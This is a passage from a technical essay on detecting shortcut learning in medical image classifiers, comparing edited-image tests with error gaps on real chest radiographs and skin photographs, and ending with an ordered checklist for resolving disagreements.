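The robust classifiers are the paper's main check on the quality of the edits. If most edited images still showed a pneumothorax, the classifier trained with outlines should have flagged most of them, but it flagged 18%. This makes a general failure of the editing unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a flaw in the edits that affects only the ordinary classifier, which had a different design and different training images.

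A more direct check would be to score real images of re-expanded lungs with the drain still in place. The CANDID-PTX test set has 16 images with a drain and no pneumothorax, but Pérez-García and colleagues don't report accuracy on them separately. The test set has 1,865 images, so getting all 16 wrong would lower overall accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Even 16 images would have been informative, because the edit test predicts such a high error rate. At 82%, the classifier should raise false alarms on about 13 of the 16, which gives a 95% interval of 57% to 93%. If it had flagged only 3, the interval would have been 7% to 43%, and the edited images would clearly have been misleading.

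For COVID-19, the team had far more material. The source of the positive images also supplied 1,914 real negative images, which the team used only to train and tune the robust classifier. The other classifier had never seen these images, so the team could have tested it on them and compared the results with those on the edited images. If it had flagged nearly all the real negatives too, that would have strongly supported the edit test.

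Pérez-García and colleagues say that their pneumothorax result agrees with the Munich studies, and it does in two respects. In both, drains without a pneumothorax cause serious errors, and networks trained with more outlines make fewer of them. This agreement is good evidence that tests on edited images correctly predict the direction of these effects. It can't confirm the 82%, because the Munich studies tested other classifiers and report AUROC instead of errors at a threshold.

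The team also added pacemakers to radiographs of healthy chests to test two programs that outline the lungs. A score for overlap with the correct outline fell from 97.4 to 85.0 for a program trained mostly on healthy people, and from 95.5 to 87.3 for one trained on more varied patients. A pacemaker can hide part of the lung, so adding one can cause errors even if the program hasn't learned a shortcut.

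### When one disease becomes a shortcut for another

*RoentMod* applies editing to a different problem. Many networks detect several diseases at once and may use one as evidence for another. The researchers use RoentMod to add a disease to a normal radiograph, then examine the scores for all the other diseases, expressing each as a percentile of the network's scores across a whole collection.

All four networks tested responded to diseases that should not have affected their scores. In Ark+, a recent foundation model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for all the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points. In ElixrB, another foundation model, the scores for pneumonia and pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) rose by 58 to 75 points when something else was added.

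Two radiologists examined 800 edited images and judged 93% of them realistic. For six of the eight diseases, they saw the disease the edit was meant to add in 89% to 99% of images. The researchers dropped the other two diseases, emphysema and lung nodules, partly because the edits added them less reliably. The radiologists saw no real images for comparison, which the researchers acknowledge may have made the ratings too favourable.

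They also found unrequested enlarged hearts in 92% of the images with added edema, which is medically plausible because heart failure often causes edema, and in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other diseases. If a network's score for an enlarged heart rises after someone adds pneumonia, the network may be detecting an enlarged heart that the editor added. A rise in the score for hernia after someone adds edema is better evidence of a shortcut. Because the editor can make unrequested changes, a test with drains should check whether it has changed the heart or lungs.

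The researchers then trained a network on 65,315 real NIH radiographs and 136,000 generated ones, most of which were edited copies with an added disease. The table compares its AUROC with that of an existing network trained only on NIH images. Both test collections contain real images from other hospitals.

| Test images | Training | Enlarged heart | Edema | Effusion | Pneumonia | Hernia | Mass |
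|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PadChest | NIH only | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| PadChest | With edited images | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| CheXpert | NIH only | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.54 | – | 0.58 |
| CheXpert | With edited images | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.57 | – | 0.59 |

AUROC rose in 10 of the 11 comparisons, mostly by a few hundredths. This agrees with the edit tests, in which the retrained network's output changed much less when other diseases were added. But the extra images came from a generator trained on a third hospital's radiographs, and that variety could have improved AUROC by itself. Testing a network trained on the same number of generated images without added diseases would help show whether the variety or the added diseases raised AUROC.

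The correction also went slightly too far. Each edited training image had only one added disease, and the retrained network tended to score a disease too low when another was present. Hospital patients often have several diseases, so the network's false-negative rate on real images with two or more is worth measuring.

### Two radiographs of the same patient

Winkler's group could photograph a mole before and after drawing on it. The closest equivalent for a chest drain is a pair of radiographs of one patient. Radiographs from before and after insertion are a poor choice because the lung re-expands between them. Those taken just before and just after removal are better, because doctors normally wait until the lung has re-expanded before removing the drain. If the classifier's score falls after removal, the drain's absence is the most likely reason.

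Posture, breathing and the X-ray machine can still differ between the two images. Pairs from patients who kept their drain throughout would show how much the score varies for those reasons. For pacemakers, radiographs from a few days before and after the operation could be used in the same way, since heart size usually changes little in that time.

*RoentMod* assembled 3,261 pairs of real radiographs in which the patient developed one of the tested diseases within two years, but used them only to measure how similar the images were. Researchers could use the same pairs to check whether the classifier's scores for unrelated diseases rise as much when a real disease appears as when one is edited in. Patients may also have developed other illnesses in that time, so radiologists would need to check for those first.

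### How the edit studies compare

The table includes earlier results from Weng and colleagues and from Xing and colleagues. It leaves out studies that tested only real images, unless they are relevant to a result from edited images.

| Study | Artifact or other cue | Edit result | Real-image result | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Pacemakers | Scores change more as the training link strengthens | AUROC drop also grows | Yes, in order |
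| Weng and colleagues | Drains | Inserting drains has a clear effect, removing them has little | AUROC drop grows with the link | Yes for insertion, doubtful for removal |
| Xing and colleagues | View | Flip rate rises from 7% to 59% | AUROC falls from 0.84 to 0.70, but the gap between views stays the same | Depends on the real-image measure |
| Pérez-García and colleagues | Drains, with the pneumothorax erased | False alarms on 82% of images, or 18% for the classifier trained with outlines | In Munich, other classifiers fail on the same kind of image, and outlines help | Yes, in direction; size unknown |
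| Pérez-García and colleagues | Hospital markings, with COVID-19 erased | False alarms on 94.5% of images, or 24% for the robust classifier | No result for real negative images from the same source | Can't tell |
| *RoentMod* | Other diseases | Scores for unrelated diseases rise, but much less after retraining | AUROC rises in 10 of 11 outside comparisons after retraining | Yes, in direction, but extra training data could explain the rise |

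## What to conclude when the two tests disagree

Several of the comparisons on skin images and chest radiographs were inconclusive because the published numbers allowed more than one explanation. A team with access to the classifier and the images can usually reach a conclusion, since most disagreements have only a few possible causes.

### Splitting an 18-point gap

Suppose a melanoma classifier flags 30% of benign lesions photographed with rulers and 12% of those photographed without, so its natural error gap is 18 percentage points. When a team erases the rulers from the first group of photos, the classifier flags 23% of them, so the removal effect is only 7 points.

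These results are consistent. If the edits are faithful, the ruler accounts for 7 points of the gap and case mix for the other 11, by the identity given earlier for natural gaps. The 11 points are the difference that remains, 23% versus 12%, when no picture has a ruler. But if each erased ruler left a faint edge with half the ruler's effect, a perfect edit would have lowered the rate by 14 points, and case mix would account for only 4.

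When the team inserts rulers into the photographs that had none, the false-positive rate rises from 12% to 17%. This 5-point effect can differ from the 7-point effect of removal because more of the lesions that dermatologists chose to measure have scores near the threshold. If the raw scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a ruler that adds 0.22 to every score raises the false-positive rate from 12% to 17% for photographs taken without rulers and from 23% to 30% for those taken with them.

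Chance could also explain the difference. Even with 1,000 lesions in each group, the 95% intervals would be roughly 3 to 7 points for insertion and 5 to 9 for removal, if few decisions changed in the opposite direction.

### The four outcomes

In the table below, edit sensitivity is high if it clearly exceeds the effect of an edit that leaves the artifact in place. The natural error gap is large if its confidence interval excludes zero and a clinic would care about a difference of that size.

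| Edit sensitivity | Natural error gap | Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Large | A shortcut causes many of the errors | Erase the artifact and see how much of the gap disappears |
| High | Large | The classifier reacts to the editing, and the cases are also harder | Redraw the same area but keep the artifact; test a reference classifier |
| High | Small | The classifier reacts to traces of editing | Redraw the same area but keep the artifact |
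| High | Small | The shortcut helps on most of the real images | Calculate error rates separately for each true class |
| High | Small | Scores move without crossing the threshold | Calculate the net flip rate at the clinic's threshold |
| High | Small | The cases are easier, which hides the effect | Test a reference classifier |
| High | Small | There are too few real images | Calculate an interval for the gap |
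| Low | Large | The cases are harder | Test a reference classifier; ask experts to diagnose the same images |
| Low | Large | The classifier does not treat the inserted object as the artifact | Insert artifacts cut from real photographs; run an artifact detector |
| Low | Large | Removal leaves part of the artifact | Run an artifact detector; ask an expert; erase a wider area |
| Low | Large | The classifier uses a companion cue, something that tends to accompany the artifact | Erase the two cues separately and together |
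| Low | Small | The classifier does not rely on this type of artifact | Test other types |
| Low | Small | The artifact raises some scores and lowers others | Compare the unsigned score change with that of an edit that keeps the artifact |

Both numbers can be high for unrelated reasons, so two high numbers aren't enough to attribute the gap to the shortcut. In the example above, the classifier does use a shortcut, but most of the gap comes from the lesions. A team that removed the shortcut completely would still see a gap of about 11 points and might conclude that its correction had failed.

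### High edit sensitivity and a small gap

The first explanation to rule out is unintended editing, because an editing program can change far more than the artifact. In *Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Generative Inpainting on Bone Age Estimation*, Matsuoka, Farina and colleagues (2025) used a general-purpose image generator to remove labels and markers from 200 radiographs of children's hands. They instructed it to preserve the anatomy, but their mask allowed changes anywhere. The average error of a network that estimates bone age rose from 6 months to 30, mostly because the generator had also made the bones look more mature. Someone who saw only the scores could have concluded that the network relied heavily on markers.

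Restricting the edit to a mask doesn't fully solve the problem, because many diffusion editors compress the whole image, edit the compressed version and then expand it. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) traces small changes across the entire picture, including outside the mask, to this compression.

The remedy is to compare the edited image with a sham edit, in which the same program redraws the same area but keeps the cue (*Inference Dynamics*, 2026). If a sham edit of the ruler photographs lowered the false-positive rate by 2 points, the ruler's share of the 18-point gap would fall from 7 points to 5.

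A simpler control is to tell the editing program to change nothing. *PRISM* (2025) reports that this left a medical classifier's raw outputs almost unchanged. The effect was larger in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), which used everyday photographs. Removing an object changed a model's answer probabilities by about 0.096 on average, and asking the program to preserve everything changed them by about 0.035. Editing traces alone can't explain the result, as the paper concludes, but they could account for about a third of it.

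Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, combined several controls. They trained a model that answers written questions about medical images not to report lesions they had erased. Early in training, they tested it on 143 lesions that it had found in the original images. It denied 86.7% of them after a full erasure, but only 7.0% when the team pasted the original lesion back into the erased image. It denied 7.7% when the team redrew a ring around the intact lesion, and 4.2% when they edited elsewhere in the image. The model was therefore responding mainly to the missing lesion. With an editing program not used in training, the figures were 20.3% for the ring and 12.6% for the edit elsewhere, which is a good reason to repeat these controls with more than one program.

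If the sham edit has little effect, the classifier may be using the shortcut, and the shortcut may help it on most of the real images. When an archive's ruler photographs mostly show melanomas, the melanomas that rulers help the classifier detect can offset the false alarms they cause in the overall error rate. Calculating the error rate for each true class separates the two effects. The false alarms will matter more in a clinic where dermatologists measure every mole.

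Scores can also change a lot without crossing the threshold. The shortcut then causes no errors at that clinic's current threshold, but a second clinic that chooses a lower one to catch more melanomas may get many false alarms from the same classifier.

Finally, the group of real images may look large but still be too small to show a gap. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a classifier for enlarged hearts on 22,281 radiographs. Among the 1,696 that showed a pneumothorax, its sensitivity was 0.39 ± 0.25 (95% interval). Sensitivity is measured only on patients who have an enlarged heart, and few of those in this group can have had one.

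### Low edit sensitivity and a large gap

Incomplete removal can hide most of a shortcut's effect. When Gurram's team erased half of each lesion instead of all of it, the model reported no lesion for 19.6% of them, less than a quarter of the rate for full erasure. The experiment by Weng and colleagues may also have understated the effect of drains because it removed them incompletely.

Experts can help find such remains. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist examined 36 of Gurram's erasures without knowing which images the team had edited, and still saw the finding in 16. They also reported a finding in 5 of 36 real images that should not have had one, so a few of the 16 may be false alarms. For rulers and drains, a team should likewise mix in real images without the artifact, to learn how often its experts see one that isn't there.

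Insertion can also fail when the inserted artifact lacks the features the classifier uses. For example, a network that learned to recognise rulers by their tick marks may not respond to a plain white strip. The artifact detector described earlier can catch this, although it may not use the same features as the classifier.

Companion cues are harder to find because even a perfect edit of the artifact can leave them in the image. For example, a pneumothorax classifier might give a high score to any image with a drain or a certain kind of dressing. If treated patients usually have both, the score will fall only when the team erases both.

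The label a team uses to sort the images may also be a proxy for something else. Bissoto, Hoang and their co-authors note that differences between male and female patients in chest radiograph studies often come from support devices, such as tubes and lines, rather than from sex itself. Rane and colleagues created an extreme case with skin images. They tested a network that had learned to use a black microscope circle on images in which a timestamp often appeared with the circle. The network had never seen a timestamp in training. If someone sorted those images by timestamp, the groups could still differ in errors because of the circle.

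When nobody can edit the suspected companion, retraining may help test it. Rane and colleagues trained a network to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans, and it was right 60.0% of the time. When they retrained it on people chosen so that sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of what the network had learned was apparently the link between drinking and sex. The same approach could test a companion of the drain, such as a portable X-ray machine, if there are enough images where one is present without the other.

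### Two low results and opposite signs

Low results on both tests are reassuring about the artifacts tested, but they don't rule out a shortcut involving a ruler from another manufacturer, a thicker drain or an artifact that nobody labelled. For example, a team that tested only the scale bar with the mildest effect in Winkler's study would have missed the one with the worst effect.

Searching for unlabelled groups can reduce this risk. Bissoto and colleagues (2026) used a program to sort the radiographs into 15 groups by the networks' internal features and the classifier's predictions. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these groups, a wider range than across groups based on recorded information such as age, sex and view. Pacemakers were characteristic of one of the worst groups, although only 200 of the test images had pacemaker labels. Some groups had no recognisable common feature,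 so the search can reveal a problem without identifying its cause.

When the two tests give opposite signs, the first step is to check that both subtract in the same order. If they do, both results can still be correct. Suppose erasing rulers lowers the false-positive rate by 4 points, but benign lesions with rulers have a rate 3 points lower than those without. Case mix must then contribute −7 points, meaning that the lesions with rulers would be easier to classify than the others if no picture had a ruler. This could happen in a clinic that measures plain moles at routine check-ups and rarely has time to measure other lesions. The ruler still causes false alarms there, and a reference classifier should have a gap of about −7 points.

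If the reference classifier has no such gap, the edits are more likely to be the problem. A real ruler might lower the score because the network associates it with routine check-ups, while the sharp edges of a pasted ruler might raise it. Removing real rulers and pasting in copies of them should then both raise the score, so the two edits would give opposite signs for the ruler's effect.

### Comparing with a classifier that never saw the artifact

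A reference classifier trained only on images without rulers can separate a learned shortcut from case mix without any image editing. It can't have learned that rulers go with melanoma, so if it also makes more errors on lesions with rulers, those extra errors must have another cause.

Rane and colleagues use this idea in the ICON study to test methods meant to find shortcuts. They trained ten networks on images in which 0% to 90% of the melanomas had an inserted microscope circle. They then gave the reference network, trained at 0%, test images in which the correlation between circle and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. A common method checks whether a simple classifier can detect the circle from the network's internal activations. As the correlation rose, this method attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the circle, although the network could not have learned to use it. ICON,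 the method the paper introduces, attributed less than 1% to the circle in the last two layers.

The study doesn't compare error gaps between groups of real images, but the reasoning extends to them:

**gap due to the learned shortcut ≈ gap of the tested classifier − gap of the reference classifier**

Both gaps must come from the same images and the same true class, and the classifiers' thresholds must correspond. For example, the reference classifier's threshold could be set so that it flags 12% of the benign lesions without rulers, as the tested classifier does. If it then flags 23% of those with rulers, its gap is 11 points. Subtracting this from the tested classifier's gap of 18 points leaves 7 points for the shortcut, the same as the removal test found. Because only one of the estimates depends on edits, their agreement would be good evidence that both are right.

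The subtraction assumes that, without the shortcut, the tested classifier would have had the same gap as the reference classifier. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2022) give reasons to doubt this. They trained several kinds of model to tell pairs of image categories apart, and which pairs were hard depended on the model. So a group of lesions can be hard for one network and fairly easy for another.

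Their second experiment used two groups of equal size, with no link between group and label. A network trained on both had a larger difference in accuracy between the groups than networks trained on each group separately, because it favoured the easier one. Bell and Sagun measure this with an amplification factor:

amplification = accuracy difference after training on both groups ÷ accuracy difference after training on each group separately

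The factor varied with the type and size of the network and the length of training. If the tested classifier enlarged an 11-point difference in difficulty to 14 points, the ruler would account for only 4 points of the 18-point gap, and subtracting 11 would overstate the shortcut's effect as 7 points. The reference classifier should therefore be the same type of network as the tested one, trained with the same settings. Training several copies of each will show how much the gaps vary by chance.

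Removing every photograph with a ruler from the reference classifier's training set also removes many of the worrying lesions, so the classifier may do worse on them for that reason alone. Its gap would then be too large, making the shortcut look too small. One solution is to train a second reference classifier on a set in which rulers are equally common among melanomas and benign lesions. That set includes both rulers and worrying lesions, but a ruler in it does not predict cancer.

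Three other problems can remain. A reference classifier may have learned a cue that tends to appear with rulers, such as the look of a camera that dermatologists use with them, and the subtraction would then count that cue's effect as case mix. It may also react to rulers because they are unfamiliar. Erasing the rulers and testing the reference classifier again would measure that reaction. Finally, the training set may be less clean than the team thinks. For example, shaded corners remained in Rane's images after the team had removed the microscope circles.

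### Difficult images can imitate a shortcut

Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, looked for skin images that several networks get wrong. They trained five types of network on the 2019 competition images and tested each type on every image, always using a copy that had not trained on that image. All five types misclassified the same 823 images. If their errors had been independent, at most about three images would have been misclassified by all five.

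The networks learned from the same collection, so they could have learned the same shortcut. To find out whether the images themselves were hard, the team showed six dermatologists with more than 20 years of experience 190 of the difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. The dermatologists diagnosed the difficult images correctly 29.6% of the time and the others 66.2% of the time. Their agreement with the true label, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.08 for the difficult images and 0.61 for the others. They also agreed less with one another on the difficult images.

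A shortcut inside a network can't cause a dermatologist's error, so many of these images must have been hard to diagnose by eye. Incorrect labels probably explain little of the result, because 245 of the 254 difficult images whose label source the team could trace had a diagnosis confirmed under a microscope. Some of the difficult images were blurred, and the team thinks poor image quality is part of the explanation. The comparison does exaggerate the contrast, because the 80 other images were all easy for every network rather than a random sample.

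A natural gap will appear if dermatologists use rulers more often on lesions like these. The paper doesn't report how many of the 823 difficult images contain a ruler, but Wegley's team counted 3,445 rulers in the same collection. If 300 of the difficult images contained rulers, the 823 images alone would give an error rate of 8.7% with rulers and 2.4% without, a gap of about 6 points before counting any other errors. A team could combine the two sets of labels to find the actual overlap, then repeat the calculation within each true class.

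Experts can help explain another classifier's gap in the same way. In the invented example, dermatologists could diagnose the benign lesions from both groups, with every picture cropped to remove any ruler. If they also call more lesions from the ruler group malignant, those lesions are probably harder to diagnose, which would likely explain at least part of the 11-point gap. If they do equally well on both groups, the ruler group may still be harder for the network, since images that are hard for a network aren't always hard for people.

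### Which test to trust

The argument for the edit test is that it isolates a cause, so a team that sees false alarms disappear when it edits out the rulers knows what to correct. The result may also remain useful when the classifier moves to another hospital. Veitch and colleagues prove that, among all classifiers whose scores never change with the artifact, the one with the lowest average loss (a measure of error) at one hospital also has the lowest at another hospital where the link between artifact and disease is different. The proof assumes that the disease shapes the image, that the disease is equally common at both hospitals, and that the way images arise doesn't otherwise change.

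An edit isolates the effect of everything the program changed, which in Matsuoka's study included the bones. Even a faithful edit is weak evidence of how many patients the classifier will misclassify. In the invented example, a team that looked only at edits would find only 7 points of an 18-point problem.

The argument for giving more weight to errors on real images is that these are the errors that affect patients. Gurram's results are a strong recent example. On edited images, the fully trained model did far better than nine commercial models, reporting the finding in 9.6% of images with an erased lesion, against 41% to 62% for the others. The team then tested it on 103 pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos. Each pair had one frame with a polyp and one without. The model distinguished them no better than the model the team had started from, and worse than two of the three commercial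 models in that comparison. It mainly failed by missing most of the real polyps.

The edited colonoscopy images were stills and the real pairs came from video, so that disagreement can't be attributed to editing alone. Erasing the polyps from the same video frames would have separated the effect of editing from the effect of switching from stills to video. Still, a developer who had stopped after the edit test would have expected much better results than the model gave on real video.

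Errors on real images are also an imperfect guide, because they depend on which patients are in the archive. Another hospital may have easier cases or use rulers differently. A performance gap between groups may not even reflect a fault in the classifier. Pfohl and colleagues show that when a classifier makes the best possible risk estimates for every group, any remaining differences in performance come entirely from how risk is distributed within the groups, such as when one group contains more borderline cases.

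When a clinic is deciding whether to use a classifier, errors on real images should carry more weight than the edit test, because a false alarm does the same harm whether a ruler or an unusual mole caused it. The exception is a combination that the archive lacks, such as a melanoma beside a plaster. The edit test is then the only evidence, and a high error rate on edited images is reason enough to look for real images of that combination before using the classifier on such patients. For developers deciding what to change, the edit test is more useful, provided it has passed a sham edit.

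### An order of checks

The cheapest checks come first, because they often remove the disagreement before anyone has to train a network or collect new images.

1. Confirm that both tests use the same classifier, threshold, true class and order of subtraction.
2. Calculate intervals for the edit effect and the natural gap. If either is too wide to distinguish a serious effect from none, the tests haven't disagreed yet.
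3. Run a sham edit on the same images and subtract its effect. If it is nearly as large as the original effect, fix the editing before going further.
4. Examine the edited images with an artifact detector and at least one expert, looking for remains of the artifact and for changes to the lesion or lung.
5. Erase the artifact from the same real images that produced the gap, and split the gap into the artifact's effect and case mix.
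6. Test a reference classifier on both groups, before and after the erasure, and compare its gap with the case-mix part of the split.
7. If the two still differ, look for companion cues by editing them together with the artifact or by retraining on images that break the link.
8. Collect new real images for the combination that remains in doubt, preferably pairs that show the same lesion or patient with and without the artifact.
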